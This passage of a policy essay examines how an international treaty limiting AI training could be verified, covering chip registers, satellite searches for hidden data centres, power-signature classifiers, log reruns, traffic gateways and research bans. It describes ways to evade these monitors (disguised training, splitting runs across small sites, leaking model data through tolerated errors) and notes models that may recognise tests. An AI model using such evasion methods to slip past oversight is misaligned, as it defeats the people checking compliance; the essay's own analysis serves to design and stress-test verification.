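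Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 15,824, and the threshold equals about 758 H100s. That many chips could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 15 days. Chips split among several data centres still count together if a network lets them work as one.

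An exporter must find out what checks a foreign data centre makes on its clients, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. If the data centre won't provide this information, the exporter has to assume the worst. The rule also applies to chips that companies have already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre will need permission if it later starts renting enough of the chips' capacity to Chinese companies. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

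These requirements would produce some of the records that a worldwide inventory needs. Malaysia may add more. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the country's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. But the American rule limits only who may use the chips, so an American company could train a model of any size in a Malaysian data centre that had to refuse a Chinese competitor.

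It might not survive a challenge in court either. The Commerce Department used to advise companies that export rules did not cover computing power as a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which suggests it thought it needed new powers. The House has passed the bill but the Senate has not. The department nevertheless maintains that much of this trade has been illegal since 2023.

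China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, although Xi and Trump promised more cooperation on AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It would be hard to persuade China to accept a register of chips if it looked like another way of enforcing American export controls.

### Looking for undeclared sites

If the records don't account for every chip, inspectors have to look for the missing ones. Large data centres are hard to hide because of the electricity they use. A site with hundreds of thousands of AI chips needs about as much as a small city, and even public satellite images show the transmission lines that supply it. A developer could bury the lines, but satellite images would probably show the digging. The chips also turn nearly all of that electricity into heat, which infrared cameras can detect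 from above.

Some industrial sites use about as much power as data centres, so Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to make sure that nobody has turned it into a data centre. A visitor would immediately recognise the server racks and cooling equipment.

They expect intelligence agencies to find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. Satellites are only somewhat useful for finding sites with 1,000, and for smaller sites inspectors have to rely on evidence from purchases and people. They can compare sales records with the register, watch the black market and the repair trade, and interview builders, cooling engineers and hardware suppliers. A worker at the site may also report it. Police can pose as buyers or sellers of chips in their own country, but governments are unlikely to let foreign police do the same.

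Scher and colleagues rate these methods as very useful or somewhat useful but don't estimate the odds that any will succeed. They also think no government had a large secret AI data centre in 2025, so there was no record of successes and failures to calculate the odds from.

Even if analysts can detect most secret data centres, false alarms could be a serious problem when searching for smaller ones. Suppose a country has 1,000 industrial sites that use enough power for 10,000 H100s, and one of them is a secret data centre. If satellite analysts have a 90% chance of flagging the secret data centre and wrongly flag 5% of innocent sites, they would send inspectors to about 51 sites, probably including the right one. Inspectors could visit them all within weeks. But if the secret data centre has only 1,000 chips, and 200,000 buildings use enough power to hold it, the same error rate would produce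 about 10,000 false alarms.

A violator could exploit this by spreading a project over many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that groups of about 5,000 chips might together carry out a large training run, and that a developer who wanted to avoid detection would have a reason to train this way even if it was inefficient. Each site would be harder for satellites to spot, but the project would involve more buildings, deliveries and people who knew about it, so informants would become more useful.

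### When China makes more of its own chips

Most of these methods work because AI chips pass through a few companies in Taiwan, the United States and their allies. China is building its own supply chain, led by Huawei. Chips that Chinese factories make and sell at home don't appear in foreign sales records, and foreign governments can't withhold them.

Suppose a country owns 600,000 H100-equivalents, half imported and half made at home. If foreigners know the number of imported chips to within 2% and domestic chips to within 20%, they could be wrong by 6,000 imported chips and 60,000 domestic ones. Better import records would hardly improve their estimate of the total. 60,000 chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in 19 days.

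Under an agreement, inspectors could count new Chinese chips at the factory, as they would other countries' chips. If inspectors could not prevent smuggling or monitor production, Scher and colleagues would consider banning new AI chips. A ban would deprive everyone of the chips' harmless uses, and inspectors would still have to make sure that no factory was breaking it.

A large Chinese chip industry outside an agreement would weaken the threat to cut off supplies to China and to any country China was willing to sell to. The new American rule also tightens control over who can have advanced chips made abroad, which gives Chinese designers another reason to use Chinese factories. Every year that those factories run without inspectors, they add chips to a stock whose size foreigners can only estimate.

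## Checking what known data centres are doing

The same chips can run the existing AI that MIRI's draft permits and do the training it forbids, so inspectors have to find out what registered chips are doing. The chips' owners, however, will want to keep their models, code and customers' data secret.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task in two. Inspectors must confirm that the work an owner declares is genuine, and that the chips are not also doing undeclared work. Some methods are good at one of these and useless for the other.

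### Slow links between groups of chips

When many chips train a model together, groups of them work on different data and must keep exchanging the changes they make to the model. Chips that answer users' questions only have to send and receive text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using this difference by letting, for example, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything else.

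If each of the 128 chips produces 2,000 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, the group needs a link of about one megabyte a second. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, so sending a full set of changes through that link would take more than two days. Inspectors would have to check the cables regularly, but they would never see code or data. According to the paper, operators would probably need to make only minor modifications to existing equipment.

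The method suits a high computing limit better than a low one. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s alone would take 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only about 226 days to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24. Slow links also become less of an obstacle as developers learn to exchange less data. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes Covenant-72B, a model whose developers compressed the changes 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. That would cut a two-day transfer to about 22 minutes.

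### Recognising training from its power use

In each step of training, the chips run text through the model, work backwards to find how each of the model's numbers should change, and then update those numbers. When people use a finished model, the chips only run text through it. Working backwards takes about twice as many operations as running the text forwards, so training on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much energy as running it through a finished model.

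In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether software could recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and took readings once a second. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at telling training from other work using half a minute of readings.

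It wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work. If 100,000 chips were all serving customers, that rate would produce about 3,000 false alarms every half-minute. But a forbidden run would occupy many chips for hours or days, so inspectors could ignore brief alarms on single chips.

In April, Ansari (2026) noted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against owners who were trying to fool them. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test in June. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise AI training and retrained the classifier to recognise them. The classifier caught every kind of disguise it had been trained on. In the last round, they designed disguises by studying how the classifier worked, and it caught only 43–87% of those it hadn't seen before. It caught at least 99.6% when the disguised training used several chips. This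 is encouraging because large runs need many chips, but the test used no more than eight at a time.

All of this depends on readings that the owner's software reports and could falsify. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* by clamping a sensor to the power cables of an Nvidia H200. The sensor took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. From 930 recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of computing, their classifier distinguished training, ordinary AI use and other work with 97% accuracy. Training stood out mainly because the chip's power dipped briefly during each update.

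They also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time without having seen them before. The fourth mixes small updates into long stretches of ordinary use, and the classifier caught it 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule that checks for the dip in power raised this to at least 98%, but Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so it might do worse against a new one.

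The disguises in the test also reduced training speed by 28–69%. A run that would otherwise take 100 days would take between 139 and 326, giving inspectors more time to notice it.

Rahman and Tajdari say their method preserves privacy because it never reads the model or its data. The external sensor is harder to fool, but it might reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite researchers who used physical signals from chips to work out a model's design and even reconstruct users' text. An owner would therefore want to control who could keep the recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, and neither team has tried its method in a data centre whose owner was trying to cheat.

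### Rerunning part of the log

Power readings can show that a chip is training something, but inspectors also need to know which model it is and how much computation has gone into it. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that they rerun randomly chosen parts of the owner's work. For a training run, the procedure could go like this:

1. The owner regularly saves a snapshot of the model and records the code and data used since the last one.
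2. The owner gives inspectors a hash of each record. A hash is a short code calculated from the data. Inspectors can't work out the data from it, but if the owner later alters the data, the hash will no longer match.
3. Inspectors choose some of the intervals between snapshots at random.
4. A computer that both sides trust loads the snapshot from the start of each chosen interval, repeats the training and compares the result with the next snapshot.

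The results rarely match exactly, because different chips and software round numbers differently. A system described in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore allows a small error. If *x* is the list of numbers on record and *x*′ is the recalculated list, it accepts the record when

‖*x*′ − *x*‖ / ‖*x*‖ ≤ *τ*

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list treated as a vector, and *τ* is the largest error allowed. For example, if the record contains the numbers 3 and 4 and the rerun gives 3.003 and 3.996, the error is 0.005/5, or 0.1%. A *τ* of 1% would accept that and a *τ* of 0.01% would reject it. If inspectors set *τ* too low, they will accuse honest owners of cheating, and if they set it too high, they will accept false records.

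The chance of finding at least one false interval is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*, where *f* is the share of intervals that are false and *k* is the number inspectors check. If 1% are false and inspectors check 300, the chance is about 95%, as it was for the sales records. If only 0.1% are false, they have to check about 3,200 for a 96% chance.

Even 1% is far too much in a large data centre, because 100,000 H100s would need only seven hours, or 0.08% of a year, to reach MIRI's limit. To have a 95% chance of catching a false record of those seven hours, inspectors would need to rerun about 3,800 intervals. If the year's log were divided into a million equal intervals, that would be 0.38% of the work, which about 380 H100s could do in a year.

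This is a modest number of chips, but both sides would have to trust them. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors supply and guard the computers, while the owner controls the room around them and everything that leaves it. They list building such clusters as work still to be done. Researchers also need better ways to detect forged logs, because an owner might be able to invent records of training that never took place and have them pass the check.

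### Work that never enters the log

The sampling calculation assumes that the log is complete. If an owner honestly records 95% of the chips' work and leaves out the rest, every interval that inspectors check will be genuine. They therefore also have to compare the log with what the chips could have done:

unexplained chip-hours = (number of chips × hours) − declared chip-hours − idle chip-hours

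In a year, 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours, and a training run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. If inspectors use power meters to estimate how long the chips were idle, and their estimate could be wrong by 5% of the total chip-hours, the owner could hide 44 million chip-hours, enough for about 60 such runs.

Baker and colleagues accept that external sensors are best suited to rules that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. Even keeping the errors fairly small might take one sensor per chip, or millions worldwide.

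Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, instead propose a gateway through which all traffic into and out of the data centre would have to pass. The gateway would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to inspectors, who could later pick some and require the owner to produce the original data for a rerun. An owner who had secretly trained a model would then have trouble sending it out disguised as answers to customers.

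The gateway would also have to block hidden signals in the timing and metadata of messages. Both sides could use passive splitters in the optical cables to monitor it, so they wouldn't have to trust the same processor.

The gateway is still only a design. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

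Even with a perfect gateway, an owner could hide information in a model's answers, because inspectors have to allow small errors when they rerun the calculations. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that makes AI calculations exactly repeatable would close most of this gap, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has released some.

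The gateway also can't stop an owner from training a forbidden model and using it inside the building. If that model did AI research, its most valuable results might fit on a few pages.

### Hardware that signs reports or refuses work

A chip with the right security features could sign a certificate stating which code and data it used and what result it produced. If the chip couldn't run anything without issuing a certificate, inspectors would have a complete log and wouldn't need to infer its activity from power use or network traffic.

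Some AI chips already have part of what this requires, such as confidential computing, which lets several parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing one another's data. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test a model confidentially.

These features are probably too weak to rely on against a hostile government. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the circuits of a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

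Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) would put the security in a separate processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure designed to resist tampering. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), this processor could issue receipts showing which data the chip had processed and how. It could also block forbidden work, which would give whoever controlled it the power to stop permitted work too. All the data would have to pass through this processor, and Ansari notes that nobody has yet published how much this would slow the chip down.

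### Inspectors and the time the other methods need

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. They could compare the equipment with the register, check the cables and install cameras and power sensors. They can't see what a chip is calculating, so they would also need to question staff and examine code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that even temporary access to code would help, because inspectors could use known jobs to train a classifier for that data centre. The owner's staff could accompany inspectors everywhere, as escorts have done during nuclear inspections for decades, but inspectors would still learn more from such access than from power readings or hashes.

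| Method | What it shows best | What inspectors learn | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow links | Groups of chips are not cooperating on a very large run | How the chips are connected | Proposal, based largely on existing equipment |
| Power readings | A chip is training something | Physical readings, which might reveal parts of the model | Tests on one to eight chips at a time |
| Rerunning the log | Declared work took place | Hashes and the results of reruns | Needs trusted clusters and better tests for forgery |
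| Gateway | No undeclared results have left | Hashes | Design and software simulation |
| Signing hardware | All work since installation | Signed certificates or receipts | Some features on sale, but probably insecure |
| Resident inspectors | The equipment matches the register | Whatever they see and hear | Available now |

In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But 17 months later, Ansari still classed FlexHEGs and other ways of counting a chip's operations as plausible ideas without working prototypes. Ansari also cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would come into use after another four years. The total would be five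 and a half to eight years.

The two estimates are compatible, since one covers a tested device for existing chips and the other covers new chips in widespread use. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that methods relying on people will be ready before technical ones. They think owners could probably get round the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems.

Better training methods could use up a limit's safety margin in less than two years. An agreement signed now would therefore have to start with inspectors, slow links and power sensors, and limit computing strictly enough to allow for their errors.

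### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting problems, which takes the same calculations as answering customers. A developer can run these attempts on one group of chips and update the model on another. A power sensor on a chip in the first group would correctly show ordinary use, even though the chip is helping to train a model.

Counting only the updates could make a training run look much smaller than it is. Suppose a developer trains an existing model further with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, five times the limit in MIRI's draft. If 90% of the computation goes into attempts, the updates account for only 5 × 10^22 FLOP, half the limit.

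The published tests give little idea of how well a classifier would detect reinforcement learning. Rahman and Tajdari don't list it among their types of training run, and Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three kinds of undisguised training, none of which was reinforcement learning. Their classifier did worst on training disguised as short updates among long stretches of ordinary use, a pattern that resembles undisguised reinforcement learning.

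A log would help inspectors tell training from serving customers better than a sensor would, because the two differ in where the model's answers go and whether the model changes. Answers to customers leave the building, whereas a training program uses the model's attempts to update it. Inspectors could also take a hash of each model in use. If the hash is the same every week, nobody has trained that copy, although the owner might have trained another one elsewhere. Slow links between groups of chips would help less because, as Rahman points out, reinforcement learning is easier to spread across distant computers than pretraining.

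### Training spread over many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, which uses several clusters, from decentralised training, in which members of a community contribute computing power. In a common method, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then all the sites average their changes and continue from the result.

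Splitting a training run across data centres can defeat inspectors who examine one site at a time. If three registered sites each declare a run of 4 × 10^23 FLOP, each is under MIRI's limit, but if all three are training the same model, the total of 1.2 × 10^24 is over it. Rerunning the logged training could expose this, because after each exchange with the other sites, a site's snapshot of the model would contain changes that its own data couldn't explain. But to work out the total, inspectors in different countries, or cloud companies with the same customer, would have to share what they found.

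Small unregistered sites are harder to check because no inspector is there to read a meter or ask for a log. Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, simulated a developer linking many sites over the internet, each too small to require registration under MIRI's draft. Together, the sites could exceed every computing limit Rahman considered, although the cost rose steeply for the largest runs.

The evidence is better for runs near MIRI's limit than for larger ones. Covenant-72B, the largest published run of this type, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of what the draft allows. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, but some of the simulated runs had up to 250 times as many.

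Rahman doubts that authorities could find these sites by monitoring internet traffic, because the sites would need no more bandwidth than an ordinary household has and their traffic would probably be encrypted. Registering chips would work better, especially if the registration rule counted a cluster's memory as well as its speed, because a site needs a lot of memory to hold a large model. Authorities would also depend on whistleblowers and conventional intelligence work.

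### Military data centres

Governments will be especially reluctant to let foreign inspectors into military data centres, but exempting these sites could defeat the limit.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests fitting FlexHEGs to the chips in these data centres and disconnecting the buildings from all outside networks. Only short, verifiable statements would leave, such as confirmation that no run had exceeded the limit. Foreign governments would learn almost nothing else, but they would have to rely entirely on devices that are still at the design stage.

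The host government would also have to be sure that the devices weren't spying on it or able to sabotage its computers. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on a simple, public design, and that the host scan every device and take a random sample apart. Even if all this worked, the devices couldn't monitor a military data centre that didn't have them, and governments could continue racing one another there in secret.

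## Restricting research and the people who do it

A limit on computing power becomes less effective as researchers find better methods and training data, so MIRI's draft would also forbid some research. Inspectors would have to monitor people as well as machines to enforce that ban.

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for it. If computing requirements keep falling, home computers will eventually become dangerous, and it would be wrong to monitor those even if anyone could. A single discovery could also cut the requirements suddenly. Researchers might also develop a different kind of AI that needs far less computation. People learn from much less data than AI models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. There is good evidence that requirements are falling steadily. A different kind of AI is speculative, but a register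 of chips would do little to control it.

### What the ban would cover

Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- methods of training AI outside monitored sites or evading the computing limit
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

People could still develop AI for particular purposes, such as diagnosing disease, discovering drugs or modelling the climate, provided this did not advance AI's general abilities.

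A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would divide restricted research into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody could do. It would advise researchers on borderline cases and could propose moving the boundaries. The earlier version of the draft, published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let the head of the agency move them immediately in an emergency, as with the computing limit, so a researcher's work could become illegal overnight.

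Each government would have to punish violations severely enough to deter them, and set up a secure way for researchers to report forbidden discoveries they made by accident. It also could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

It is hard to predict whether research on a particular application will have general uses. The inventors of the Transformer tested it mainly on translation, so an official applying Article VIII in 2017 might well have approved the project.

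### Whom inspectors would watch

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such a ban, but doesn't specify exactly which research the ban should cover. Scher considers three kinds of violator: a government with a secret project, a known AI company that generally obeys the law, and academics or small groups who might act out of conviction. He thinks the people who matter most to frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

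The table gives the estimates in MIRI's draft. The last column assumes that everyone is interviewed once a year and that each interviewer conducts 200 interviews a year.

| Group | Approximate size | Interviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds | A few |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | 25 |
| People attending top AI conferences | 70,000 | 350 |
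| Employees of major AI hardware companies | 1 million | 5,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | 50,000 for every 10 million |

Governments could easily interview the smaller groups, and the draft would also let them track where researchers work. But if someone who had never worked for an AI company developed a new kind of AI, governments would not be watching that person.

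Most researchers would probably stop if their work became a crime. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this speculative. If progress is proportional to effort, and the computation needed for a given ability would otherwise fall six-fold a year, then with 10% of the effort efficiency would improve by only about 20% a year (6^0.1 ≈ 1.2). A 100-fold safety margin would then last about 26 years instead of two and a half. However, domestic penalties would not deter a government from running its own secret project.

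### Looking for secret research

Scher lists 28 measures, eight of them for finding or discouraging secret projects. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective. Agencies could look for suspicious hiring and chip rentals, intercept communications, recruit informants and read published research. They would first watch known experts and organisations, then search for unknown ones.

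Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. If each member of a secret project has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 100 members has an 87% chance of being reported that year, while one with ten members has an 18% chance.

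Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent mistreatment. This would protect her from foreign inspectors, but if she worked on her government's secret project, the overseers would be the people she most feared.

Scher would also use lie detectors for screening, although scientists have not established that they are reliable. Suppose that 20 out of 20,000 researchers are breaking the ban, and that a lie detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 16 guilty people and about 2,000 innocent ones. Being flagged might justify checking someone's records, but it would be very weak evidence in court.

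International judges could issue search warrants for homes, offices and computers. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows surprise inspections, but no state has ever requested one. MIRI's draft would allow up to 20 a year in each country and require access within 24 hours. While waiting for access, inspectors could watch the site and search anyone leaving it, but people inside could still erase their files.

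The last two measures are sting operations, in which police pose as recruiters for a secret project or as customers for hidden chips, and public statements by national leaders that nobody may take part in forbidden research, even on a superior's orders.

### Inside declared laboratories

Known AI companies would have to accept closer monitoring, for which Scher lists twelve measures.

| Measure | Main limitation |
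|---|---|
| AI reviews all code, experiment logs and research documents | Inspectors must be sure it sees everything and that nobody can fool it |
| Auditors work at the laboratory full-time | They may learn trade secrets |
| Software monitors researchers' work computers | Researchers may use other devices |
| Researchers work in secure rooms without personal devices | Very intrusive |
| Researchers register plans in advance | Nobody can reliably predict where research will lead |
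| Officials review results before publication | Computer scientists often share work as they go |
| Companies keep records for inspection | Weaker evidence than auditors would provide |
| Several employees sign statements that no forbidden research is taking place | Ineffective against a skilled violator |
| Officials teach researchers the rules and how to report violations | Does not detect violations by itself |
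| Outsiders test models for unexplained improvements | Models may recognise tests, and secret models escape them |
| Chip-design software companies check how customers use their tools | Relevant only if the ban covers chip design |
| Inspectors examine new chips and their designs | Relevant only if the ban covers better chips |

Scher prefers automated reviews that pass only suspicious cases to people. An automated code reviewer could report that a program contains a new training method without showing inspectors the program. Employees would lose less privacy than if a foreign official read their messages. But somebody would still have to decide what counted as suspicious and keep evidence for anyone accused.

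Anthropic has volunteered to accept some outside scrutiny. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can choose the evaluators and change the terms, which a company under a treaty could not do.

Scher warns that officials could misuse some of these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblowing channels carry little of this risk, but a record of everything a scientist types could help a government silence her.

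### Checking research through chips

Five more measures would use chips that inspectors already monitor. The most useful would be to check training code for unfamiliar methods, because this would limit the damage from undetected research. A secret group might invent a method on a few unregistered chips, but they would probably need a large data centre to build a powerful model with it, and inspectors could notice the method there.

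Inspectors could also examine training data, look for patterns of computing that resemble experiments, read what people ask AI models to do, or require chips that run only approved models. Reviewing data would be difficult because researchers don't yet have reliable ways to prove which data went into a model. Film and software companies have tried locks similar to those chip restrictions to prevent copying, with poor results.

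The last three measures would keep dangerous tools and knowledge from spreading. Governments could prevent companies from developing AI that can do AI research, protect the files of any that already exist, and keep unpublished methods and data secret. One proposal would limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data. But testers can't yet prove that a model lacks an ability, and Scher doubts that companies could protect their files from a determined government.

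Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem. Barnett found that eight H100s are enough for much of the forbidden AI research, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. No one has measured the success rate of any of Scher's 28 measures against such research, so a government would have to judge for itself how far to trust them in combination.

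### When AI does the research

In September, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that "leads" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work entirely by itself in any area Anthropic measured, but in August about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

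Anthropic calculated the 26% itself from internal messages and documents. The share of tasks that Claude leads is also a poor measure of its share of the progress, because one good idea from a person may matter more than a thousand routine experiments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence about automated research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to publish. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking indicators such as how much research spending goes on equipment rather than staff. Inspectors could check that against a company's accounts.

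METR's study of Anthropic shows that outsiders can learn a lot when a company gives them access but may be able to share little of it. METR interviewed staff and saw results from unreleased models, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said that publishing the details could give competitors a roadmap for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Supporters of a research ban give a similar reason for reviewing papers before publication.

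As AI does more of the research, inspectors will have fewer people and more computing to watch. A secret project now needs both experts and chips, but Scher expects it will eventually need only chips. It would then have few members who might report it, and interviews with scientists would reveal less.

Such a project might also fit on very few chips. Suppose a chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and an AI doing research needs 100 tokens a second. Sixteen chips, the most anyone could keep unregistered under MIRI's draft, could run 320 of these AIs. The head of Amazon's AGI laboratory said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people in the world to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget. The AIs might be much less talented than those people and would need more chips for experiments, but they could work around the clock.

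Automation would also weaken a ban's deterrent effect. If 90% of researchers stopped but AI made the others ten times as productive, research would continue at its original speed. Diario Popular reports that some Anthropic employees said in informal polls that AI let them work up to 12 times as fast. However, METR found that the company's overall progress had only about doubled in speed.

Inspectors would face fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring AI agents than to monitoring people. Anthropic says it already checks every action its internal agents take. According to Mint, Anthropic's software examined more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 reach a person. Software can therefore monitor research on this scale, but these figures don't measure how many violations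 it misses. A company hiding forbidden research would also not want the monitoring to work.

To catch people who use ordinary AI services for forbidden research, inspectors would need software that reads all users' questions and the models' answers. A measure aimed at a few thousand scientists would then cover everyone who uses AI on a monitored chip. Scher would rather prevent the development of AI that can do such research, but judging by Anthropic's figures, it may be too late.

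### Earlier attempts to keep knowledge secret

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before governments required it. In 1940, Leo Szilard and others withheld papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes one of these papers, which showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite incorrectly and used heavy water instead, which they could never get enough of. Withholding this result may have delayed Germany by years, although much of the basic science was already public.

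The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about the design of nuclear weapons "restricted data" by default, even if a private citizen worked it out. The law came too late to stop the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, and nine states now have nuclear weapons. In 1979, a court stopped *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the same subject.

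No terrorist group is known to have built a nuclear weapon, but this may be due more to the difficulty of obtaining uranium or plutonium than to secrecy. An AI researcher who learns a forbidden method may already have enough chips to test it. AI can also help turn a leaked paper into a working program. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems had to reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

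Encryption is a closer comparison because it is also software. Until 1996, the US government treated encryption as a military item and restricted its export. It has also issued hundreds of secrecy orders on patents related to encryption. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle, sued because he needed a licence to publish it or discuss it at conferences. A district court agreed that his program was protected speech. The controls held back commercial use for a time, but encryption is now in every smartphone.

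At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed on guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, which ruled out some especially dangerous experiments, such as copying genes for toxins. Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may agree to stop, but the agreement doesn't show that everyone obeyed it. The biologists also gave up only certain experiments, whereas AI researchers would have to abandon the main goal of their field.

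Governments could also make it easier for researchers to stop. From 1994, an international centre helped former Soviet nuclear scientists find peaceful work so they would not sell their skills to other countries. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year, about the price of 170,000 H100s. The money might tempt many of them away from secret projects, but not those who believed in the work.

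### Free speech and academic freedom

A ban on teaching certain methods would affect people who had no intention of building superintelligence. A lecturer who could not tell which parts of a subject were legal might drop all of it, and students would learn less about the systems they were supposed to make safe. Scher and colleagues answer that most uses of AI would remain free, and that superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom because perhaps one to ten people would control it. That answer is persuasive only if superintelligence is a real prospect and the ban would prevent it.

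In the United States, the ban would also face a constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat an order against publishing AI research as a prior restraint, a government order that blocks speech before it happens. To justify one on national security grounds, the government must show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

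The research that MIRI most wants to stop may have the strongest legal protection. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not the billions of numbers inside a finished model, because researchers write the algorithms for other people to read and discuss. University research would probably have more protection than company research.

In *The Progressive*'s case, the government could cite the destruction nuclear weapons had already caused. Mark and Scher noted in 2025 that AI had caused nothing comparable. The July attack on Hugging Face gives the government a more concrete example to show a court, but a break-in at one company is far less serious than irreparable damage to the country.

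Mark and Scher think a law requiring a licence to release a model would be easier to defend. It would need clear standards, prompt decisions and a right of appeal, and the government would have to justify each refusal. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Because Scher also helped write MIRI's draft, their doubts about a research ban carry more weight than their confidence in licensing.

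Licensing the release of models would still let researchers share methods for building them. Governments could instead forbid certain experiments while allowing people to publish theory. That would be easier to defend in court, since courts have often upheld rules about what software does even when they regarded the code as speech. But inspectors would then have to find experiments that may need only eight chips.

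A treaty would not solve the legal problem, because treaties are subject to the U.S. Constitution. If American courts struck down the research ban, American scientists could legally publish methods that Chinese scientists would go to prison for studying, and the Chinese government could read them too.

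## How far the monitoring would reach

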